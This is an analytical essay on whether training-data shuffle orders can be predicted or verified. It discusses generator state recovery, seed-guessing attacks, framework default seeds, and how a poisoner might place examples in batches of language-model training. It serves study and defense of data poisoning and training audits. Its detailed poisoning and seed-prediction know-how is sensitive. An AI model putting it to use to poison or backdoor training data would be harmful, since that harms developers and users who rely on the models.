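*zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is about a developer who has promised to delete somebody's data. The developer must retrain the model without the deleted examples, but could cheat by assembling batches of permitted examples whose combined gradient imitates that of a batch containing the deleted ones. Shumailov and colleagues used the same idea to plant backdoors with clean images. With 256 examples, one deletion and batches of 10, the developer has about $2.7 \times 10^{17}$ possible batches to choose from. A developer who can't choose gets only 26 batches per epoch, and the chance that one of them works is far smaller.

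Wang and colleagues use a verifiable random function to take the choice of seed away from the developer. The developer has a secret key and a matching public key. Given an input, the secret key produces a random-looking number that outsiders can't predict. It also produces a proof that anyone can check with the public key, so the developer can't alter the number. This works only if the developer can't choose the input freely. Otherwise, they could keep trying inputs until one gave a convenient order.

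The method doesn't help if the dataset contains a near-copy of a deleted photo. Every shuffle will include the copy, which will affect the model in almost the same way as the original. Wang and colleagues propose a separate proof that flags such copies, but they leave open what the developer should do about them. Removing a copy might, for example, violate the rights of the person who contributed it.

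In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose a scheme in which people earn rewards on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, by training models. A participant might cheat by submitting a model they had trained earlier. To prevent this, the scheme computes the seed by hashing the previous block of the ledger together with the participant's identity. Nobody can know the seed before that block exists, so a model trained in advance will have used the wrong batches. Once the block exists, the seed can be public, and their security analysis assumes that the attacker knows it.

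The participant publishes a hash of the weights after each stage of training. A verifier then picks a few stages at random, asks for the weights before and after each one, and repeats the training in between. If a participant fakes 20 of 100 stages, ten spot checks have less than a 10% chance of missing all of them. The verifier must keep the selection secret until the participant has published the hashes, because a participant who could predict it would train only the selected stages.

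Zhao and colleagues thus let everyone know the data order. Knowing it in advance doesn't help a participant cheat, because they have to process the batches in that order anyway. The verifier's selection is kept secret because knowing it would help them cheat.

These spot checks take much less computation than zero-knowledge proofs. Zhao and colleagues estimate that such proofs add at least 1,000 times the original computation, while their own method adds at most a tenth. But their basic check requires the repeated training to produce exactly the same weights, which PyTorch's developers don't guarantee across different machines. Zhao and colleagues argue that high numerical precision would keep the differences too small to hide useful cheating. Choi and colleagues regard some hardware noise as unavoidable and allow a margin of error.

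| Design | What sets the order | When outsiders can compute it | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Hash of the data and a random number | Once they have the data hashes and the number | Try another number and train again |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | Public random bits, or a hash of the committed data | Once the commitments and any random bits are public | In the hash version, alter an example and start over |
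| Wang and colleagues | Verifiable random function | Once the developer releases the numbers | Try other inputs, unless a rule fixes them |
| Zhao and colleagues | Hash of the previous block and the participant's identity | Once the previous block exists and they know the identity | Register another identity, if the system allows it |

All four designs can tolerate a public order as long as nobody with a stake in the result can choose it. In the designs by Choi, Waiwitlikhit, Zhao and their colleagues, the dataset is also complete before anyone can compute the order. But if an open project publishes its seed while still collecting data, outsiders can add examples after learning the seed, although each addition may change the order they are trying to predict.

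## Can an outsider reconstruct a generator from its outputs?

Keeping a seed secret helps only if nobody can work it out. A generator is deterministic, so an outsider who obtains its state can continue the sequence without the seed. In state recovery, the outsider works backwards to that state from numbers the generator has produced. The outsider can also guess, trying possible seeds and comparing each result with something they have observed. Security researchers have done both to real software, but they always had some trace of the generator's output to work from. Outsiders get much less of this from a training run than from a poker site or an image generator.

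### Why the Mersenne Twister is predictable

Matsumoto, Saito and colleagues (2006), in *Pseudorandom Number Generation*, describe a generator as a state and two functions. The update function $f$ turns each state into the next one, and the output function $o$ turns each state into a number for the user:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t), \qquad \text{output}_t = o(s_t)$$

Both functions are normally public. If an observer can undo $o$ and has seen enough outputs to cover the whole state, they can apply $f$ themselves and produce every later number.

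An older design, the generalised feedback shift register, shows this in its simplest form. It keeps its last $n$ outputs in memory and makes each new one from two of them:

$$x_{j+n} = x_{j+m} \oplus x_j$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for XOR, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. For example, if $n = 3$, $m = 1$ and the first three outputs are 0110, 1011 and 0011, the fourth is 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101 and the fifth is 0011 ⊕ 1011 = 1000. Anyone who has seen three outputs in a row has the complete state and can compute every later output. Practical versions often use an $n$ between 60 and 1,000, so the observer needs to see more outputs first.

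The Mersenne Twister, which Makoto Matsumoto and Takuji Nishimura published in 1998, is a more elaborate relative of this design. Its standard version keeps 624 words of 32 bits each and makes new ones by the rule

$$x_{k+624} = x_{k+397} \oplus \left(x_k^{\text{top}} \,|\, x_{k+1}^{\text{low}}\right)A$$

The bracket joins the top bit of one word to the lower 31 bits of the next, and $A$ is a fixed matrix of zeros and ones. Multiplying by $A$ only XORs bits together. *It Is High Time We Let Go Of The Mersenne Twister* (2019), a critique of the generator, describes the state as a vector of bits and the update as a linear map, which means that every bit of the new state is the XOR of a fixed set of bits from the old one.

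Before outputting a word, the generator mixes its bits in a step called tempering. This makes the outputs more evenly distributed, but anyone can reverse it. Tempering repeatedly XORs a word with shifted copies of itself. For example, shifting 1011 two places to the right gives 0010, and XORing the two gives 1001. The XOR doesn't change the first two digits, so they must have been 10 originally. XORing 10 with the last two digits, 01, gives 11, which recovers the original 1011. The real version has more steps and longer words, but each output still corresponds to exactly one word of the state.

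The observer therefore needs 624 consecutive outputs in full. Undoing the tempering on each one recovers the 624 words of the state, and the update rule then gives every later output.

The generator has this weakness despite its excellent statistical behaviour. Over its full cycle of $2^{19937} - 1$ steps, every possible run of 623 consecutive outputs appears equally often, except that the run of all zeros appears one time fewer. If the starting state were truly random, someone who had seen 622 outputs could do no better than chance at guessing the next. But 623 outputs contain 19,936 bits, one fewer than the state, so they leave only two possible states, and one more output settles which is right. Even very good results on randomness tests are therefore no evidence that a generator is hard to predict.

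Matsumoto warns in *Mersenne Twister Home Page*, much as Python's developers do, that the generator is for Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates quantities by running many random trials, and is "not cryptographically secure" as it stands. For comparison, Matsumoto and colleagues cite the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, which is much slower than the Mersenne Twister. An efficient way to guess its next output would also be an efficient way to factor a class of large numbers, a problem mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades when Matsumoto and colleagues wrote.

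It is hard for an outsider to see 624 complete outputs in a row, because most programs use random numbers without displaying them. Published work, including *I Forgot Your Password* (Argyros and Kiayias, 2012), also covers reconstruction from partial outputs.

Machine-learning software also uses three other generators, PCG, Philox and Threefry. In their survey, Prabhu and colleagues treat none of them as cryptographically secure. This finding is weaker than the one about the Mersenne Twister, because it means only that developers have no guarantee against prediction, and doesn't show how to predict the outputs. The 624-output argument relies on the Mersenne Twister's own update rule and tempering step, so it doesn't apply to the other three.

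### Guessing the seed

An attacker can guess the seed without understanding the generator's internal design if they have the code, a manageable list of possible seeds and an observation to test each guess against. This takes far less output than reconstructing the generator from its outputs alone. With a 32-bit seed, one complete 32-bit output would rule out all but about one of the 4.3 billion wrong seeds, and a second output would almost certainly rule out the last.

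In the best-known example, a group at the firm Reliable Software Technologies broke the card shuffle at PlanetPoker, an internet card room, as Arkin, Hill and colleagues describe in *How we Learned to Cheat in Online Poker*. The site had displayed its shuffling code to show players how fair the game was. Before each shuffle, the program seeded its generator with the number of milliseconds since midnight on the server's clock. A day has 86.4 million milliseconds, so the program could produce at most 86.4 million of the roughly $2^{225.6}$ possible decks.

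The group synchronised their program with the server's clock, which cut the candidates to about 200,000. In Texas hold'em, a player sees their own two cards and then three shared ones. Those five cards can fall in about 26 million ways, so the chance that any of the wrong decks would match them was below 1%. The matching deck showed every opponent's hand and the cards still to come. An ordinary PC could do the search during the hand. The flawed software came from ASF, which supplied most online poker games at the time. According to the group's account in Datamation (1999), ASF changed its algorithm after the group contacted it.

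Like an open training project, the poker site had public code and a seed drawn from a small range. But a card game has to show each player part of the shuffled order, which let the attackers test their guesses, while a training run doesn't show outsiders any of its shuffled order.

Websites also reveal random values. When someone forgets a password, a site can email them a random token that lets whoever has it set a new password. Argyros and Kiayias predicted such tokens in software written in the PHP programming language, which let them take over user accounts. The vulnerable programs included MediaWiki and Joomla, which run many websites. Their methods included recovering seeds, narrowing down values that came from clocks, and reconstructing the state of the Mersenne Twister. They argue that the same principles apply to any system with a weak generator or an easily guessed seed. This is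 true of the generators, but an attacker also needs a way to see their output, and systems differ greatly in how much they reveal.

The federated learning attack by Prabhu and colleagues, described earlier, exploits both a clock-based seed and visible output. There are about ten million possible start times, or about 23 bits of uncertainty, and the attacker can test guesses offline against the noisy model updates that participants receive. The software increases the seed by a predictable amount each round, so one correct guess gives the noise for every round. But this seed produces only the privacy noise and doesn't set the order of training data.

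### Recovering seeds from published images

The closest demonstration in machine learning is in *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues, 2025). The researchers studied diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture appears. A seed determines the starting noise, and the prompt, a text description of the desired picture, steers the rest of the process. Artists sell good prompts, so the researchers studied whether a thief could work one out from a finished picture, and found that knowing the seed would help.

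PyTorch's CPU generator, a Mersenne Twister, makes the seed easier to find because it accepts 64-bit seeds but uses only the lowest 32 bits. Seeds 5 and 4,294,967,301, for example, produce identical noise. Even a large, randomly chosen seed therefore produces one of only about 4.3 billion possible sequences. This limit applies to anything that uses the generator, not only image noise.

To test a seed, Mächtle and colleagues generate its noise and compare it with the picture. They make the comparison in the compressed form that the model works with internally, which for a 512 × 512 picture has 65,536 numbers. If $z_i$ are the picture's numbers and $\epsilon_{s,i}$ are the noise values from seed $s$, the score is the mean squared difference:

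$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(z_i - \epsilon_{s,i}\right)^2$$

The seed with the lowest score is the answer. The attacker doesn't need to know the prompt or generate any trial pictures, so each test is quick.

This works because the starting noise strongly affects the finished picture. In a test with 1,000 prompts, changing the seed altered the picture more than changing one style word did, with median changes of about 0.7 and 0.4 on a standard measure of visible difference. The effect is spread thinly across the picture, though. A first pass with 8,192 of the 65,536 numbers worked, but using fewer made the search noticeably less accurate.

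The full search took about 140 minutes per picture on two server processors and found the correct seed for all 50 pictures tested. The researchers had downloaded the pictures as ordinary JPEG files from CivitAI, a site for sharing AI-generated images. The site listed the true seeds, which the researchers used only to check their answers.

For that perfect score, the team chose pictures whose noise they already knew had come from the CPU generator, and assumed that the attacker knows the model, its settings and how it produces noise. They defend the assumption about the model by noting that the 50 most-liked uploads on CivitAI in August 2025 came from only seven models.

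According to the paper's summary, an attacker could recover about 95% of seeds at 140 minutes each, but this is a projection from other tests. In one of these, the program picked the true seed out of a group with 100,000 random alternatives for 95% of 895 pictures. Separately, about 95% of user-chosen seeds fell within the 32-bit range. Only the 50 selected pictures went through the full search.

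Some image tools drew their seeds from only 100,000 possible values, which made the seeds much easier to recover. With that range, the team recovered all 1,000 seeds it tried, in an average of 85 seconds each.

The full search tested 4.3 billion seeds in 140 minutes, or about 511,000 per second. The table applies that speed to the other cases, but this is only a rough guide because the work needed to test one guess varies.

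| Source of the seed | Possible seeds | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Poker server's clock, after synchronising | 200,000 | 0.4 seconds |
| Federated server's clock, ten-second window | 10 million | 20 seconds |
| Milliseconds since midnight | 86.4 million | 3 minutes |
| 32-bit seed | 4.3 billion | 140 minutes |
| 64-bit seed, fully used | $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ | 1.1 million years |

Mächtle and colleagues search for the seed without using the Mersenne Twister's linear structure, so the same search would work on a cryptographically secure generator with a 32-bit seed. They point out that a PyTorch add-on that encrypts the generator's output still starts from only 32 bits when the user sets a seed, so the encryption doesn't prevent the search.

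### How much a training run reveals

An image generator makes its picture from random numbers. In training, the shuffle's random numbers only determine where each example goes in the order. The examples then produce gradients, which change the weights, and outsiders see at most some summary of the result.

The most common summary is the loss curve, which typically gives one number per update. In the ImageNet run described earlier, that number would be the average loss over 256 images. It also depends on the model's weights at that moment, and a vast number of batches would give nearly the same value.

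A checkpoint saved partway through training contains far more numbers, but each weight combines the effects of all the updates so far. In the two-batch expansion, the order appeared only in the correction term. Text from the finished model is even less direct evidence, since it depends on the prompt and new random choices as well as the weights.

The order does leave a detectable trace all the same. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use it to settle disputes over who trained a model. A palimpsest is a parchment that someone has scraped clean and reused, with the old writing still faintly visible. The name refers to the effect behind the audits by Choi and colleagues: a language model's memory of its training text fades with time but doesn't vanish. Kuditipudi and colleagues imagine a developer, Alice, who suspects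 that Bob's chatbot is a modified copy of her model. She has her training examples $x_i$ and the position $t_i$ of each one in her run. She measures how probable Bob's model $\mu$ finds each example, then calculates

$$\rho\big(\{\log \mu(x_i)\},\, \{t_i\}\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation, which compares the rankings in two lists and runs from −1 to 1. Because Alice shuffled her data at random, a model not derived from hers should show no systematic link between the probability it assigns to an example and that example's position in her shuffled order. If Bob's model consistently assigns higher probability to her later examples, it is very likely derived from hers.

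Some texts are easier to predict than others, which adds noise to the comparison. Alice can remove much of this noise by subtracting an unrelated model's score for the same text. This cut the number of queries she needed about tenfold.

The test was very sensitive. For all but six of more than 40 modified versions of models from two open families, Pythia and OLMo, chance would produce a result as strong less than once in 100 million tries. In one OLMo model, the test could still detect the order of the first pass through the data after the model had trained on another 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The test also revealed an error in the documentation of a widely used Pythia model, which had apparently trained on a different version of its dataset from the one listed.

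These results depend on averaging over huge numbers of examples. The correlations were between 0.001 and 0.1. With a million examples, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.001, so even 0.01 is overwhelming evidence that two models are related. But correlations this small are almost no help in working out when a model saw a single example. Suppose a run has 143,000 batches, as Pythia's did, and someone wants to know when the model saw a particular document. Guessing the middle of the run gives a typical error of about 41,300 batches. Using the model's score for the document reduces the error only to about 41,100, even at the highest correlation of 0.1.

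Alice needs the list of positions to run the test, because she compares the probabilities with it. A positive result confirms that Bob's model carries traces of her order, but the test doesn't produce an order for someone who lacks one. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer who keeps its training data private could let outsiders run the test by disclosing part of the order, such as the relative positions of Wikipedia articles. The audits by Choi and colleagues also start from an order that the developer has supplied.

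If Alice has only Bob's text and can't query his model, the evidence is much weaker. One version of the test counts how many phrases the text shares with each batch of her training data. The typical result was no better than chance with 640,000 tokens taken directly from her own model, and the evidence became strong only with several million. Another version retrains part of Alice's model on reshuffled data and checks whether Bob's text fits the original better than the retrained copies. This version needed only a few hundred tokens, but it requires Alice's data and a checkpoint from her run.

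None of this work recovers an unknown shuffle from a training run's losses, checkpoints or text. Mächtle and colleagues recover the seed used to generate an image, the federated learning attack targets the noise added for privacy, and Kuditipudi and colleagues already know the order. The poker group did reconstruct a shuffle, but only because they could see part of it during the game.

A poisoner would also have a timing problem. They need to place their example before the dataset is final, but a run's losses and checkpoints don't exist until training has started. A seed recovered from those outputs would come too late for that run, unless the developer was still adding data. It could help with a later run only if the developer reused the seed.

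## Do framework defaults and published seeds reveal the order?

Some training tools use the same seed in every run unless the developer changes it, so an attacker can look it up instead of having to recover it. Others take a fresh random seed from the operating system, which hides the order from outsiders as long as the developer keeps the seed private. If the developer publishes the seed after training, it is too late for anyone to use it to poison that run.

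### What the frameworks do when nobody sets a seed

In their survey of February 2026, Prabhu and colleagues recorded which generator each major framework uses and where it gets a seed if the user doesn't choose one. They found no common policy.

| Framework | Default generator | Seed if the user sets none, according to the survey |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch on a CPU | Mersenne Twister | Operating system, or the clock on Windows |
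| PyTorch on a GPU | Philox | Operating system |
| TensorFlow | Philox | Operating system |
| JAX | Threefry | None, because the user must supply one |
| Keras | That of the framework underneath | The fixed string "global_seed" |
| tf.keras (the TensorFlow version of Keras) | TensorFlow's | A random whole number from 1 to 1 billion |
| NumPy | PCG64 | Operating system |

The operating system is a good source of seeds. On Linux, PyTorch's CPU generator reads 64 bits from `/dev/urandom`, a file that supplies secure random numbers. The Mersenne Twister uses only 32 of those bits, enough to hide the order from an outsider who has seen no trace of the shuffle.

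PyTorch's seeding is weaker on Windows. In *GeneratorImpl.cpp* from version 2.6 (2025), the CPU generator takes its seed from the clock whenever the compiler defines a label called `_WIN32`. As at the online poker site, someone who knows roughly when the program started has fewer seeds to try. The text of the survey limits the problem to 32-bit Windows, but this seems to be a misreading of the code, because compilers also define `_WIN32` for 64-bit Windows. PyTorch's developers comment in the same file that the function's behaviour is "probably not the right thing to do".

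TensorFlow has two levels of seed, one for the whole program and one for each random operation. According to *set seed* in the version 2.9 manual (2022), TensorFlow picks a random seed if the developer sets neither. If the developer sets only the operation's seed, TensorFlow combines it with a default program-wide seed, and the operation produces the same sequence in every run, so anyone who reads the code can predict it. An older copy of TensorFlow's source file *stateful random ops* lists Philox as the default generator, as the survey does.

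The survey's most alarming entry lists the fixed string "global_seed" as the seed for Keras, which would give every program the same starting point. The current manual doesn't support this. The default seed in Keras' *SeedGenerator class* is "None", which makes Keras use an internal, program-wide seed generator. The page mentions no fixed string, and all the seeds in its examples are whole numbers. "global_seed" may be the name under which Keras stores the seed rather than the seed itself, so the entry is weak evidence that Keras programs are predictable.

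The small range of seeds in tf.keras is a more ordinary weakness. An attacker who can check guesses could try all one billion seeds in about 33 minutes at the speed of the image-seed search.

JAX has no default seed. Its developers want programs to be reproducible, so every program must contain or receive a seed. Prabhu and colleagues worry that this leaves security entirely to users, who may know little about it. A user can draw a seed from the operating system and keep it private, or type 0 into a script and put the script online, and JAX treats both seeds the same way.

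### The tools that do the shuffling

The survey covers what happens when a program needs random numbers and nobody has set a seed. But the tool that shuffles the data may set its own seed, whatever the framework does elsewhere. Some PyTorch tools do this and others don't. Hugging Face's Trainer, a popular program for training language models, also has its own default seed.

| Tool | Version or date | What sets the order by default | Can outsiders know the seed in advance? |
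|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch DataLoader | June 2025 | Order of the dataset, with no shuffle | No seed needed |
| PyTorch RandomSampler | 2.5 (2024) | A number from PyTorch's main generator | Not if that generator's seed came from the operating system |
| PyTorch DistributedSampler | 1.5 (2020) | The epoch number | Yes |
| PyTorch DistributedSampler | June 2025 | 0 plus the epoch number | Yes |
| Hugging Face Trainer | 5.12.0 (2026) | 42 | Yes |

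By default, PyTorch's standard data loader does not shuffle, according to *torch.utils.data* (2025). Unless the developer turns shuffling on, it takes the examples in the order the dataset lists them, so anyone with the dataset knows the order.

When the developer does turn shuffling on, the loader uses RandomSampler. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.utils.data.sampler* has the steps:

1. At the start of each epoch, the sampler takes a large random integer from PyTorch's main generator.
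2. It creates a new generator and uses that integer as its seed.
3. The new generator shuffles the positions of the examples.

The new generator runs on the CPU even if the model trains on a GPU, so the shuffle uses the Mersenne Twister rather than Philox. If nobody has set a seed and the computer runs Linux, the first integer depends on randomness from the operating system, so outsiders can't predict the order.

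If a developer sets the main seed to 42 in a public script, an attacker can work out the shuffle order, but they also have to reproduce every earlier use of the main generator. For example, a program may draw the model's starting weights from that generator before it shuffles the data. Adding a layer to the model would then use up more random numbers and change the shuffle, even if the seed and the data are unchanged.

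DistributedSampler is easier to predict because its seed has a constant default. Developers use it when several processes, usually one per GPU, train a model together. Each process computes the full shuffled order and then takes its own share of the examples. If the processes used different seeds, some examples would go to two of them and others to none. The constant default gives them all the same seed without any communication.

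PyTorch's *Source code for torch.utils.data.distributed* shows that the sampler creates a fresh generator for every epoch, with the seed

$$s_{\text{epoch}} = s + \text{epoch number}$$

The seed $s$ defaults to 0 and epochs are numbered from 0, so a 90-epoch run uses seeds 0 to 89. Other random numbers drawn by the program don't affect the order. PyTorch 1.5 had no $s$ and used the epoch number alone, which gives the same seeds. In 2020, anyone could therefore have known the default seeds for a 2025 run, though a change in the shuffling code could have changed the orders they produce.

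Choosing a different small value of $s$ helps less than it seems to. A 90-epoch run with $s = 1$ uses the seeds 1 to 90, so it repeats 89 of the 90 orders from the default run, each one epoch earlier. All the runs with $s$ below 1,000 together use only 1,089 different orders. In the commit message *Add warning and example for seeding to DistributedSampler*, PyTorch's developers describe consecutive seeds as "low-entropy", or unusually regular, but say that this probably doesn't matter, because no run has enough data or epochs to cause statistical problems. That is a reasonable judgement about statistics, but the message doesn't address whether someone might want to predict the order.

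The developer also has to give the sampler the new epoch number each time. If they forget, the sampler uses the same order in every epoch, which turns random reshuffling into single shuffling and makes the order even more predictable.

Suppose the order is again C E A D B, as in the hand shuffle from the first section, and two processes share the work. Five items don't divide evenly, so the sampler copies the first one to the end, making C E A D B C, and deals the items out in turn. One process gets C, A and B, and the other gets E, D and C. If each process handles one example at a time, the combined batches are (C, E), (A, D) and (B, C). The model therefore trains on C twice in that epoch. Such repeats are small exceptions to the usual rule of once per epoch, and the seed determines which examples are repeated.

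A developer can also make RandomSampler predictable by accident. PyTorch lets developers create a separate generator and pass it to the data loader. In PyTorch's *GeneratorImpl.h*, also from version 2.6, the default seed for a new generator is the constant 67,280,421,310,721. A developer who creates a generator for the shuffle but forgets to seed it will get the same order in every run, because the shuffle will use this public seed instead of the main generator's secret one.

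By default, the Trainer sets its seed to 42 at the start of training. The data order has a separate seed setting, but if the developer leaves it empty, the Trainer uses the main seed. SBERT's *Training Arguments* lists the same defaults for Sentence Transformers, a library for training models that turn sentences into lists of numbers for comparison. A developer who accepts the defaults in either tool therefore gets a known seed for the data order.

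These defaults don't cover every run. PyTorch's samplers work only on datasets with numbered examples. For data that arrive as a stream, the developer's code sets the order, so the relevant seed is the one in that code, if it has one. PyTorch also has an option, off by default, that delivers batches as soon as they are ready, even if an earlier one is still loading. With that option on, the seed still determines which examples share a batch, but the order of the batches can depend on how quickly each one loads.

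Seeding from the Windows clock or from tf.keras's range of a billion values is poor practice, but an attacker still has to search for the seed and test each guess. With DistributedSampler and the Trainer, the attacker already knows the seed if the developer keeps the defaults. The survey's table has no separate entries for samplers, so a reader who looked up PyTorch there would find a default that hides the order and might not realise that a common way of training on several GPUs doesn't use that default.

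### When outsiders learn the seed

A poisoner needs the seed before the dataset is final, so a disclosure that comes too late to help attack one run can still help attack the next.

When a data order is published after training, as Pythia's was, anyone can look up which batch contained a particular document, but it is too late to add a document to that batch. The same is true of the OLMo order that Kuditipudi and colleagues used.

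A published seed may not give the real order. When a run stops and restarts, Hugging Face's Trainer normally skips ahead to the batch where it left off. Skipping can take a long time, so developers can turn it off, but the resumed run then sees different batches from those an uninterrupted run would have seen. Mistakes in the records, like the one in a Pythia model's documentation, can also make the reconstructed order wrong. An auditor therefore needs a log of what the software actually loaded, or at least a record of every restart.

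Publishing an order also reveals less about future runs than publishing a seed. An order applies to only one dataset, so it is out of date if the developer adds a million documents and trains again. If the developer reuses a published seed, though, an outsider can compute the new order as soon as they know the new dataset's size and the code. For example, if a project publishes its seed in January, after one run, and reuses it in June, outsiders have the seed five months before the second run. Tools with constant default seeds reuse them unless someone changes them.

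If the June run uses exactly the same data, the order is the same, but a poisoner has no new example to add and could benefit only by changing the content of an existing one. If the data have grown, the poisoner may have been able to contribute examples, but can't compute the new order without knowing how many examples there will be. Reusing a seed is most dangerous when an attacker can predict the size of the next dataset and still influence its content.

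If the developer turns the feature on, Hugging Face's Trainer can upload the model, its configuration and a draft description to the company's website during training, each time it saves a checkpoint. The uploads are public unless the developer or their organisation chooses otherwise. One version also uploads the latest checkpoint so that others can resume the run. To continue the original shuffle exactly, a checkpoint has to include the generator's state or enough information to recompute it. Anyone who downloaded such a checkpoint would have the remaining order without needing to recover the state by other means.

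For a fixed dataset, this still comes too late. But if a model keeps training on new data, its developer should keep the generator's state private until that data is final.

Fine-tuning services train an existing model further on data that a customer uploads. If a service reports the seed when the job ends, the customer learns it only after training. If the service lets the customer set the seed, the customer knows it beforehand but may still not know the order, since a closed service doesn't have to publish its shuffling code. In either case, the customer chose the data and could have poisoned them without knowing the seed.

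The poisoner might instead be someone who wrote the customer's data, such as a user whose messages a company uses to fine-tune a model. A seed that the service shows only to the company doesn't help that user, but one that the company puts in a public script and reuses every month might.

A developer can control when the seed is revealed by following NumPy's advice to draw a fresh seed and log it. PyTorch's *torch.random* (2019) describes a function that draws a seed and returns it. Another function returns the main CPU generator's initial seed, so a developer can record it even if they didn't choose it. With DistributedSampler, the developer would have to pass the seed to every process.

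Open projects that publish their training scripts while still accepting data are the most exposed, because outsiders may have months to use the seed. If the script uses a constant default seed, that seed was public before the project began.

Keeping a script private protects the seed less if the developer picks a familiar number. The experiments and manuals cited so far use 0, 42, 1234 and 1337, all of which an outsider might guess. But before the run starts, the outsider has no output to check a guess against, so they wouldn't know which number was right unless the script was public. Even someone who knows the seed still has to find out how long the list of examples will be and where their own will be in it.

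## Can a known order be turned into a chosen position?

A poisoner who has the seed and the code still needs to know which position their example will occupy in the dataset. In a small public dataset, they may be able to find this in the file. For text on the web, the position depends on other people's decisions, most of which come after the poisoner has uploaded the example.

### How one extra example changes the order

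The hand shuffle of A, B, C, D and E used draws of 1, 3, 0 and 1. A program has to derive such draws from the generator's raw output, for example by dividing each raw number by the number of positions still available and keeping the remainder. If the raw numbers are 81, 47, 78, 35 and 62, the first four give the same draws as the hand shuffle when there are five items. The table shows what happens if somebody adds a sixth item, F, and keeps the same seed.

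| Raw number | Draw with five items | Draw with six items |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 1 (remainder from 5) | 3 (remainder from 6) |
| 47 | 3 (from 4) | 2 (from 5) |
| 78 | 0 (from 3) | 2 (from 4) |
| 35 | 1 (from 2) | 2 (from 3) |
| 62 | Not needed | 0 (from 2) |

The order changes from C E A D B to B A F E C D. In batches of two, (C, E), (A, D) and (B) become (B, A), (F, E) and (C, D), so no two items that were in the same batch are still together. With this method, if an attacker's count of a million-example dataset is off by one, they can predict an example's position no better than by guessing.

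Other methods preserve more of the old order. A program can give each example a random number in turn and then sort by those numbers. If the new example is last in the file, the sort places it somewhere among the others, which keep their sequence. If it is first, every other example gets a different number and the whole order changes.

An attacker who replaces an example avoids this problem. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes this kind of attack, with fixed batches and each poisoned example in the same position as the one it replaces. That assumption fits an attacker who can edit a finished dataset, but not one who uploads a new page and hopes a crawler finds it.

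### From a web page to a batch

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment on someone else's web page would end up in a language model's training data. To avoid posting anything on real sites, the researchers took pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, replaced existing comments with their own, and ran the pages through the published filters for Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

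Only 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they scanned had comments. The software that extracts a page's main text kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Rules about matters such as length and repetition then let through 28.8% of the pages, a language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1% of the rest. Together, the three filters kept about 5.5%, so the overall chance was

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

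or 0.13%. This is an average over all pages, including the great majority without comments. On a page that has them, the chance was about 4%.

Even an attacker who knew these rates couldn't predict which pages would survive, or exactly how many. If they expected 250 to get through, the actual number would typically differ by about 16, and by more if pages from the same site tended to pass or fail together. So the attacker wouldn't know how much their poison had lengthened the dataset, let alone how much everyone else had added.

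Removing duplicates didn't affect whether the planted comments survived in this test, but it still affects the prediction, because deleting a duplicate of an unrelated news story shortens the list. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training, which can remove an example's effect without changing its position. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed poison made of gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

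The surviving pages still have no position in the training order, because the developer has to decide how much to use from each source. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, and Wikipedia supplies 0.067%. A developer can repeat a small, trusted source several times and use only part of a large one, so a page might appear three times or never. An outsider would need to know the proportions and the rule for picking pages to predict the order.

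Language models also usually train on sequences with a fixed number of tokens, commonly made by joining documents end to end and cutting the result into equal pieces. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the pieces are 2,048 tokens long, a 1,680-token document has about an 82% chance of being cut in two, and the shuffle may send the parts to different batches. With pieces of 8,192 tokens, the chance is about 20%. Adding a page near the start of the data moves every later cut.

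Some datasets are too big to shuffle all at once. The software may instead fill a buffer with, say, 10,000 examples, send out one at random, and replace it with the next example from the file. An example waits 10,000 turns on average, so with batches of 256 it usually comes out within about 40 batches of its place in the file. That is about 0.01% of a run through 100 million examples, so anyone who knows the file order can predict an example's rough position without knowing the seed. Developers can prevent this by splitting the data into many files and shuffling the order of the files as well.

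Events during training can change the batch order in ways that can't be predicted from the seed. A restarted run may lose its place in the order. When the loss jumps, engineers sometimes go back to an earlier checkpoint and skip the batches that came just before the jump. Every later batch then arrives sooner than planned, and the skipped batches may include a poisoned one.

### Timing an attack on data collection

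In the established case of timed poisoning, the attacker predicts when someone will collect the data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied Wikipedia, which developers download as official snapshots. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time probably won't appear in the snapshot.

At the time, however, the snapshot software started on the 1st and 20th of each month and worked through articles in order of their ID numbers at a steady pace. An attacker could therefore use the previous snapshot to predict roughly when the software would reach each article. Most of Carlini and colleagues' predictions were within 30 minutes of their best estimate of the true time, which was uncertain by about another 30 minutes. Since about 32% of reversions took more than an hour, a well-timed edit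 had a fair chance of appearing in the snapshot.

They estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, though bans and editing limits would probably keep the real figure lower. The median for other languages was 8.2%. They made no edits themselves.

Timing helps an attacker on Wikipedia because a bad edit doesn't last long. A poisoned training example doesn't need to be timed this way, because once the dataset is final, the example normally stays there until it is used. Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia take its snapshot in random order over 24 hours. If moderators need 2.5 hours to catch a bad edit, this would protect about 90% of articles from a single edit made at a random time. Keeping a training shuffle secret doesn't offer the same protection, because it leaves all the poison in the dataset.

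Carlini and colleagues' other attack, split-view poisoning, doesn't require timing. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures. An attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and serve different pictures. In 2023, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million, for $60.

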